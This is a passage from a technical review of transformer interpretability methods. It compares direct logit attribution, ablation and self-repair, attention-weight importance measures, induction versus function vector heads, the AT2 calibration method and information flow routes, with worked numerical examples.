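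In the two-component example without normalisation, d is (0, 4) and DLA correctly gives 0 for A and 2 for B. In a deeper model, d / S is only one part of g. The rest comes from later components that read z and change their outputs, and from changes in S. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the direct effect of a replacement, with all other components held at their original values, from its total effect, with later components free to respond. DLA equals the size of the direct effect if S is fixed and the replacement is zero, whereas ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

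The difference is largest for components early in a circuit. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name in the sentence about Mary and John have a direct effect of exactly zero, because they act at the second "John" and the answer is read only from the last position. *InversionView* (2024) argues that DLA suits only components that act directly on the output, and that for others it may pick up side effects with no causal role. It recommends following Wang and colleagues, who first used interventions to find the heads that directly affect the logits and then applied DLA only to those heads.

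DLA also assumes that a vector stays in the stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head in a four-layer model whose output does not. The proportion of head 0.2's output remaining in the stream was about 1 until the attention heads in layer 2 acted, and then it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer together erased about 90% of the output. When the researchers removed head 0.2's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the proportion stayed at 0.91, so the erasure was a response to what head 0.2 had written.

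Janiak and colleagues then built prompts that make DLA misleading, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". DLA scores head 0.2 as favouring "bottom" over "top". But the score hardly changed when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose the word. In the first-order formula, z · d and z′ · d were almost equal. The same test greatly changed the scores of four other heads with high DLA scores. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. They recommend testing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching.

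Partial erasure seems to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, their average cosine similarity was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If the two outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the next layer undoes a fifth of what the previous one wrote. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers where it did appear. A vector may therefore be close to the sum when a layer writes it, yet be partly erased by the next layer.

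### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues tested how much the results of projection and ablation differ in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention and MLP block, they projected the block's output at the last position onto the direction of the model's top answer. They also replaced that output with its value from 15 other prompts and measured how much the answer's logit fell.

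They expected ablation to have at least as large an effect as the projection suggested, since it removes the direct contribution and may break later components too. For most prompts and layers the effect was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. Ablating early layers, by contrast, had large effects even though their projections were close to zero.

To find out why, the researchers ablated one block and recomputed the projection of every later one. For example, when they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Later MLP blocks also helped compensate, because many of them had been reducing the answer's score and reduced it less once the ablated block's support for the answer was gone.

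The compensation was fairly regular in the middle of the network. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between an attention block's direct effect and the later layers' compensation explained 92% of the variance. Around the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, might explain the backup heads in GPT-2. DeepMind's model was trained without dropout and showed the same behaviour.

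A small effect under ablation can have different causes. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which one component writes x and a later one adds f, for a total of x + f. If f always cancels whatever the first component writes, the total is zero with or without that component, so it has no net effect. If f is 0 in a normal run but becomes x when the first component is ablated, the total is x either way, even though the first component normally supplies all of it. In both cases, the first component has the same DLA score and ablating it has zero effect. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at what the later component writes in the normal and ablated runs.

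Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the comparison for single heads. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and also tested several other models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of ablation.

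Part of this repair needs no response from later heads or MLP blocks. If S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that when nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the direct effect. A affected the normalised reader in the same way, but much more strongly. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation tends to disturb the scale most, and zero-ablating one head raised the right token's logit even though the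 head's direct effect was positive.

They argue that the damage to circuit discovery is limited. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they remain near the top of the ranking even if ablation understates their effects. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

Rushing and Nanda considered self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between the values for the true and false versions) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). For a later neuron or direction r, the contribution to the verdict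 was close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, r opposes the main signal even in a normal run. Weakening the signal weakens the opposition, which looks like repair although r is following the same rule as before.

Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. The researchers had chosen directions that write words related to truth or falsehood, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

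A similarity score predicted how strong these responses were. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine between the vector that the main neuron writes and the weights with which each later direction reads the stream. Its rank correlation with the size of γ was 0.73 across the 81 directions, and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. This score compares the vector with the weights that read it, rather than with the sum it is added to, so it includes some of the information in g. But it predicts only the size of γ, not whether r opposes or reinforces the signal, and it covers only the direct connection between the main neuron and the later direction.

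Some compensation doesn't depend on that connection alone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Backup heads increased their contribution, while heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Hiding the retrieval heads' output only from the direct inputs of selected backup heads made those heads barely react, so their response to full removal must have involved other components in between.

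### Ranking heads by projection and then intervening

Projection can still find important heads in a suitable experiment. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 Bs and Cs, with either 50 or 150 Bs, followed by 50 As. They prompted the model to answer with one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how much the logit difference between the words changed with the number of Bs, and looked for the heads that produced this count effect.

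They scored each head by

(average z with 150 Bs − average z with 50 Bs) · d,

where z is the head's output at the last position and d the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Unlike ordinary DLA, this score includes an alternative output. What remains missing is any response from later components and the change in normalisation. Li and colleagues prove that if these add an error of at most ε, the summed scores of a set of heads differ from the effect of intervening on the set by at most ε. The proof doesn't show that ε is small, which they have to assume. The same error also matters more for a weak effect. An ε of 0.1 would be 42% of the count effect when all the Bs came first (0.239), but only 5% when all the Cs did (1.965).

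Li and colleagues tested the scores on 500 sampled sets of heads for each of four orderings of the symbols. The summed scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of zeroing the sets, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching in average outputs from the other count. They caution that these correlations don't guarantee a correct ranking of heads.

They also compared ways of choosing the same number of heads. Each value in the table is the sum of two scores, with a maximum of 2. The first is the share of the count effect that zeroing the heads removes, and the second measures how closely patching the heads reproduces that effect.

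| Order of symbols | Largest outputs | Highest projection scores | Patching heads one at a time | Search over sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.451 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| Cs first | 0.523 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
| Alternating | 0.614 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Random | 0.488 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

Projection did 2.6 to 4.2 times as well as choosing the heads with the largest outputs from the same layers. A large vector often lies close to the sum, as A's does, although size and similarity to the sum are different measures. Neither takes account of the answer direction. Projection also did slightly better than patching heads one at a time, but that comparison is less informative because the patching method chose from a shortlist made by projection and ranked heads by patching in only one direction.

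The search over sets tested heads together and gave the best or joint best result in every ordering. With the Bs first, zeroing head 10.2 alone removed 91% of the count effect. With the Cs first, zeroing twelve heads removed only 66%. In another test, the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts with yes or no answers lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Zeroing heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

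These results are much more favourable to projection than those of McGrath and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Li and colleagues scored changes between two conditions and intervened on small sets of heads, while McGrath and colleagues scored outputs on single prompts and intervened on whole blocks. No experiment has isolated which difference matters.

The design also favours heads that act directly on the answer. Li and colleagues intervened only at the last position, and their search began with the half of the model's 384 heads that had the largest projection scores. A head that affects the answer only through later components could score near zero and be excluded before it was tested. Three of the four orderings used the same two sequences throughout, so only the random ordering shows how much results vary between prompts.

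## Attention weights as a measure of importance

A projection score requires researchers to choose an answer direction first. Attention weights need no such choice, and a simple heatmap can show which words a head reads from. Researchers use them for two purposes:

- To find which tokens matter. If the last position in the sentence about Mary and John gives most of its weight to "Mary", a researcher may conclude that this word explains the answer.
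- To find which heads matter. A researcher may pick out heads that focus on a few tokens, or heads that show a known pattern, such as attending to the word they are about to copy. Some studies look for heads whose attention resembles the gaze of human readers.

An attention weight is based on the similarity between a query and a key. In the first-order formula (z − z′) · g, the weights determine only part of z and contain no information about z′ or g.

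### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output at position i is a sum with one term for each position j that it can read from:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = OVx.

(Some models also add bias terms to f.) Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that the size of each term depends on the length of f(xⱼ) as well as on the weight. Suppose a head reads from three words:

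| Word | Weight | f(x) | Weight × f(x) | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.90 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| Mary | 0.08 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| John | 0.02 | (3, −4) | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.10 |

"When" gets 90% of the attention, but deleting its term moves the head's output by only 0.09, compared with 0.40 for "Mary". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replace the attention weight with the length in the last column, ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖.

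Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT-base, an early transformer with 144 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that many heads give very large weights to the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph, yet changing those weights didn't affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their average attention weights hardly differed.

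These results support the idea that attending to the separator works as a near no-op for a head. The attention weights have to sum to 1, so even when no token is useful to a head, the weight must go somewhere. The separator's vector is short, so putting the weight there adds little to the residual stream.

That weight can still matter if a researcher removes the token in another way. Suppose the researcher blocks the head in the example from attending to "When" before the softmax, instead of deleting its term afterwards. The softmax then raises the other weights, from 0.08 to 0.8 for "Mary" and from 0.02 to 0.2 for "John". The head's output changes from (0.15, 0.32) to (0.6, 3.2), a distance of about 2.9. "When" added almost nothing to the output directly, but its weight kept the other contributions small.

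Length, like closeness to the sum, does not account for g. If later components use only the first coordinate, deleting the term for "Mary" has no effect, while deleting the term for "When" has the largest effect of the three. Information flow routes score the same weighted vectors by closeness to the sum instead of by length.

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "Mary" also contains information that earlier heads have moved there from other words, so a large weight on that position doesn't show that the head is using the word "Mary".

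### The dispute of 2019

Most of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions came before detailed studies of individual transformer heads. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. It argued that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

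Jain and Wallace deleted each word in turn from a recurrent network's input and measured how much the prediction changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across tasks and classes, and ranking words by gradients instead gave similar results (0.08 to 0.47). In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. They suggest that agreement is lower in the recurrent network because its vector for each word already contains information about the others.

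These correlations cover every word in a text, so noise among the many unimportant words could hide good agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but note that deletion and gradients agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. They also caution that neither deletion nor gradients are the ground truth.

For the other test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks, and often found some that were almost maximally different. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the network gave the same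 score. An exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, where changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis.

This shows that a prediction doesn't depend on one particular set of attention weights. The network may still have used the words it attended to, since a text can contain several words that each support the same answer.

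Serrano and Smith also tested attention against interventions in 2019. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing some tokens with low attention had a large effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the results more favourably, saying that attention did predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better. The two accounts are compatible if attention is informative but unreliable. However, setting a weight to zero tests only what one attention layer reads from a position, and information about the word at that position may also reach the output in other ways.

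Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Such alternatives were also easy to find, because the network combines the tokens of a film review, 179 on average, into a single score that many sets of weights can reproduce.

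In their own tests, they first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained networks that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. On two news-topic tasks, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so shuffling attention on those tasks is weak evidence about whether attention can explain a prediction. On the diabetes task, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

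They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention was fairly stable on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete network that learned to make similar predictions with different attention weights. Its weights were less extreme than those found separately for each text. To judge whether they were equally good explanations, the researchers supplied them to a simpler network, which processes each word in isolation and uses the supplied weights to combine the results. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

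| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simpler network on every task, so they contain information about which words are useful. The adversary's very different weights were much worse on three tasks but equally good for anaemia. However, usefulness to the simpler network doesn't prove that the original network's predictions depended on those words, which can only be tested by intervening on the original network.

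### Focus and causal importance

Transformers have many heads, so researchers also need to know which heads to look at. One common measure of how focused a head is uses entropy. If a head reads from n positions, its normalised entropy is

−Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ / log n,

which is 0 when all the weight is on one position and 1 when every position gets the same weight. The head in the example above, with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, has a normalised entropy of 0.34.

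In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with ablation in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a value for a new row of a table from labelled example rows. The version they studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. In one of their two artificial tasks, the answer was a·b + c, and in the other it was the square of the sum of 50 numbers.

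In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 were almost equally focused. Both had an entropy of 0.22 on the first task, and their entropies on the second were 0.22 and 0.24. But ablating head 0 had almost no effect, while ablating head 2 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations on the first task. That was nearly five times the largest effect of ablating head 0 or head 1 in any layer.

A head with spread-out attention could still be important. Head 1's attention was spread out, with an entropy of at least 0.61 in every layer for which Gupta and colleagues report it. Yet on the first task, restoring its activation in layer 12 of a corrupted run moved the output by 0.196 standard deviations, compared with 0.228 for head 2 at its best layer.

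Entropy did better at locating where head 2 was active. On the first task, head 2 was most focused in layer 6, where restoring it also had the largest effect. But ablating it had the largest effect in layer 0, so even this agreement depends on the intervention. The study used two artificial tasks and three heads per layer, which is enough to show that focus may not match importance, but not enough to estimate how often they differ.

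### Which inputs does the model use?

Transformers trained on number theory allow a similar comparison for tokens. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 two-layer models to classify elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Each model receives a sequence of 128 numbers called traces and predicts whether the curve's rank is 0 or 1. The rank describes how large the curve's set of rational solutions is. The traces at prime positions determine all the others.

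Of the 200 first-layer heads across the 50 models, 198 attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. Konda then patched the residual stream of one representative model at each position, copying it from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. The patch effect is the share of the output difference that this restores, averaged over 200 pairs of curves. The table compares the patch effect with the attention of one first-layer head.

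| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention from this head. Position 11 received the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest. Three composite positions (9, 25 and 26) were in the top ten despite receiving negligible attention. Primes did matter, as one would infer from the attention weights, but the weights were a poor guide to which primes mattered.

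The table exaggerates the disagreement if other heads read from position 31, because patching the residual stream changes what all four heads in the layer can read. Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 receive the most attention across all layers, but it doesn't give the other heads' weights for each position. Patching may also understate the importance of position 11 if the paired curves have similar traces there.

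### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Researchers can look for a particular attention pattern instead of measuring focus. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their copying behaviour and argues that they also play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

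A competing explanation is based on function vector heads, whose outputs encode a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding those outputs to a run can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

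Induction heads were identified from attention alone. Each model was given sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's induction score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, over 1,000 such sequences.

They found function vector heads by intervention:

1. Average a head's output over prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task.
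2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three shared heads out of about 20. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

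Yin and Steinhardt then replaced between 1% and 20% of the heads with their average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to choose the function vector heads. Each prompt contained ten examples and a new question. Removing function vector heads this way lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

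Some of that damage came from heads that scored highly on both measures. When the researchers removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, the effect in models with more than 1 billion parameters was about the same as that of removing random heads. When they did the reverse, accuracy still fell substantially. The pattern also held when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other heads. But in the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

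The result depended on how in-context learning was measured. Earlier studies had often measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads may therefore matter for predicting long texts but not for learning a task from ten examples.

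The way the heads develop during training may explain why the scores are correlated. Across training checkpoints of the Pythia models, many function vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost the copying pattern, but no induction heads began as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function vector mechanism.

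The comparison favors function vector heads because their score comes from interventions on tasks similar to those in the test, whereas the induction score comes from random tokens. It shows that a copying pattern on random tokens is a poor guide to importance for learning from examples. Attention on the task's own prompts might be a better guide. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads with the largest causal effects in GPT-J consistently attend to the answers in the prompt's examples. Several heads with relatively large effects show this pattern even though they don't behave as induction heads on random text. But the paper examined attention after finding the heads by intervention, so its results don't show how many unimportant heads attend to the same tokens.

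### Calibrating attention with ablations

Attention predicts token importance much better once researchers have measured which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to s).

The attention is the total over the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the response that the researcher wants to explain. Setting every θₕ to the same value amounts to averaging attention over all heads, which is common practice.

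To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and ablate about half of the input tokens at random, 32 times per example. Each time, they record the probability of the original response. They then adjust the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens predicts these probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes per model, but the same coefficients then work for new texts.

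Tests of the method used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on six datasets of summaries, questions and opinions. One measure of accuracy was the fall in the response's log-probability when the five highest-scoring pieces of text were removed. The other was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random ablations.

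AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient method. It performed about as well as a method that fits a separate linear model to each text using many new ablations. Average attention worked especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, average attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 favoured tokens related to the answer. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned for a specific task.

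Scoring a new text with AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. The separate linear models need at least 32 passes per text for similar accuracy. Compared with using 32 passes, the time saved by AT2 makes up for its training time after about 2,000 texts. Compared with using 256 passes, it does so after about 250.

The scores can also be used to improve a model's answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from two passages among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and ran the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 ablations.

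AT2 starts training with equal coefficients, which makes it equivalent to the average-attention method, so its whole gain over that method comes from fitting the measured effects of ablations. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) cautions that LDS closely matches the training objective of ablation-based methods such as ContextCite, the method behind the separate linear models. AT2 has a similar objective, so its LDS is direct evidence that it predicts the effects of random ablations, but weaker evidence that it explains the response more broadly.

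The coefficients also aren't a reliable ranking of heads by importance. A head can have a large coefficient because it attends to the same tokens that the model uses, even if other heads carry the information to the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated tokens rather than heads, so their experiments can't distinguish a head that uses a token from one that only attends to it.

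## Tracing information by the closeness of vectors

Information flow routes (IFR) need only one ordinary run of the model, whereas AT2 needs tens of thousands of runs on ablated texts before its attention scores become useful. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita wanted to find the parts of a model behind any prediction, even when nobody has written a counterfactual input for it. IFR scores each vector that a head or MLP block adds to the residual stream by how close it is to the resulting sum.

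### Scoring the vectors in a sum

Suppose a vector y in the residual stream is the sum of z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₘ. IFR first computes the closeness of each one to y:

closeness(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0).

Here ‖·‖₁ is the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. IFR then divides each closeness by the total:

share(zⱼ) = closeness(zⱼ) / Σₖ closeness(zₖ).

Ferrando and Voita call the result "importance", but it is a similarity score, so calling it a "share" avoids confusion with causal importance. They took the formula from ALTI, a 2022 method for measuring how transformers mix information from different tokens.

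The closeness is easier to understand one coordinate at a time. If zⱼ has the same sign as y in a coordinate and is no larger in magnitude, that coordinate adds the magnitude of zⱼ's value to the closeness. If the signs are opposite, it subtracts that magnitude. If zⱼ overshoots y, it adds the magnitude of y's value and subtracts the excess. The table gives an example with three vectors that add up to (6, 4), which has an L1 length of 10.

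| Vector | Value | L1 distance from the sum | Closeness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the attention block | (6, 2) | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Head's contribution from "Mary" | (1, 1) | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Head's contribution from "John" | (−1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The contributions from "Mary" and "John" have the same length and add the same amount to the second coordinate, but the one from "John" gets no share because it also opposes the sum in the first coordinate. Any vector that opposes the sum overall gets a share of zero, however large it is. A component that erases what an earlier one wrote can therefore disappear from the routes, even if the erasure changes the answer.

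### Tracing back from the last position

Ferrando and Voita don't use a graph of components like the one described earlier. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token position, before and after each block, and their edges are the vectors that lead from one state to another. To explain why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", IFR does the following:

1. Run the model once on the sentence and save its activations.
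2. Start with the final state of the stream at the last position, from which the model computes its answer.
3. Split that state into the two vectors that formed it, which are the stream before the last MLP block and the output of that block. Compute their shares and keep those above a threshold τ.
4. Split the stream before the MLP block into the stream that entered the layer and one vector for each head and each position that the head reads from. Keep the vectors with shares above τ.
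5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every state that a kept edge leads back to, until the trace reaches the token embeddings.

The vector that a head brings from position j to position i is Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), the attention weight times the transformed vector, as in the work of Kobayashi and colleagues. IFR treats layer normalisation as a linear step so that this decomposition adds up exactly. It then sums the shares of all the heads that connect two positions to get one edge between them.

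The threshold τ determines how much of the graph remains. Ferrando and Voita use τ = 0.04 to illustrate the "Mary" prediction, 0.03 to compare heads in GPT-2 small, and 0.01 for Llama 2. They apply the threshold separately at every sum and don't multiply shares along a route. With τ = 0.04, a route of three edges with shares of 0.05 each would remain, although the product of the shares is 0.000125. ALTI, by contrast, carries its scores through the whole model.

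The threshold also favours MLP blocks. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens up to the final "to", so an attention block in GPT-2 small adds 168 separate vectors (12 heads × 14 tokens) to the stream at that position, while an MLP block adds one. Ferrando and Voita find that this generally gives MLP blocks higher shares than heads. They suggest that researchers could set a separate threshold for each, but do not try it.

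IFR takes the attention weights as given, so it traces what a head copies from "Mary" but not what made the head attend to "Mary". In the IOI circuit, some heads matter because they change where the name movers attend. IFR can include these heads, since they also write to the residual stream at the last position, but it doesn't measure their effect on the name movers' attention.

### The case for doing without interventions

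Ferrando and Voita object to activation patching partly because it requires someone to write counterfactual inputs, whereas IFR works on any prediction the model makes.

IFR is also faster than ACDC, which finds a circuit by patching edges one after another. On a batch of 50 IOI sentences, Ferrando and Voita compare five seconds for IFR with eight minutes for ACDC, a difference of about 100 times. The eight-minute figure comes from ACDC's developers, so the two times may reflect different hardware. The comparison also leaves out EAP, which needs only three passes through the model, so IFR can't be anywhere near 100 times faster than EAP.

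Ferrando and Voita checked whether the routes contain the right heads by comparing them with two circuits that other researchers had found by patching GPT-2 small. One was the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. The other was for a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. They counted how often each head had at least one edge in the routes.

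On IOI, most of the heads in the routes also belonged to the known circuit. A few heads outside the circuit appeared in the routes for nearly every sentence. On the greater-than task, the known heads were among the highest-scoring, but many other heads also scored highly. The two tasks gave similar routes in OPT-125m, a model with the same number of layers and heads.

This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than running the routes as a circuit. A set of mostly known heads can still omit a necessary one, and EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement showed that one missing edge can make a circuit completely unfaithful.

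### General and contrastive importance

Ferrando and Voita attribute the extra heads to a difference in what the two methods measure. Activation patching measures a contrastive kind of importance, so it finds components that matter for the original sentence but not for the counterfactual. IFR is meant to measure a general kind and find everything that contributed to the prediction, including components that play the same role in both sentences.

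They tested this on IOI by also tracing routes for sentences with three different names, such as the one about Sally. When they subtracted each head's frequency in these routes from its frequency in the original routes, the extra heads largely disappeared. Some previous-token heads from the known circuit also disappeared, which suggests that the model uses them for both kinds of sentence.

The original search for the greater-than circuit used counterfactual sentences in which the first year ended in "01". But IFR found almost the same important heads for these sentences as for those with the original years. Ferrando and Voita argue that this makes sense, because the model must still predict a number greater than 01, and "00" would be wrong. When they used "00" instead of "01", the heads known for greater-than reasoning became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because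 its results depend on the choice of template.

They are right that the template matters, but the "01" result doesn't show that patching picked the wrong heads, because a head can be equally active in two sentences while writing different information.

For example, suppose a head writes (2, 0) when the year ends in 41 and (0, 2) when it ends in 01, and the rest of the model writes (3, 3) both times. The sums are (5, 3) and (3, 5). In both cases the head has a closeness of 2 and the rest has a closeness of 6, so the head's IFR score, which is its share of the total, is 25%. Suppose a later component subtracts the second coordinate from the first. It gets 5 − 3 = 2 for the "41" sentence, and 3 − 5 = −2 if a researcher patches in the head's output from the "01" sentence. The head carries all the information that distinguishes the two years, but the difference between its IFR scores is zero.

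Subtracting IFR scores therefore finds heads that are more active in one sentence than in the other, while patching finds heads whose output differs in a way that affects the answer. The two methods agree when a head is nearly inactive on the counterfactual, which may be why "00" gave the expected result.

General importance is more useful for ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita computed IFR scores for Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from web pages. They defined "previous-token heads" as heads that take more than half of their influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads had by far the highest scores in their layers. Heads that combine the pieces of a split word also ranked near the top of their layers.

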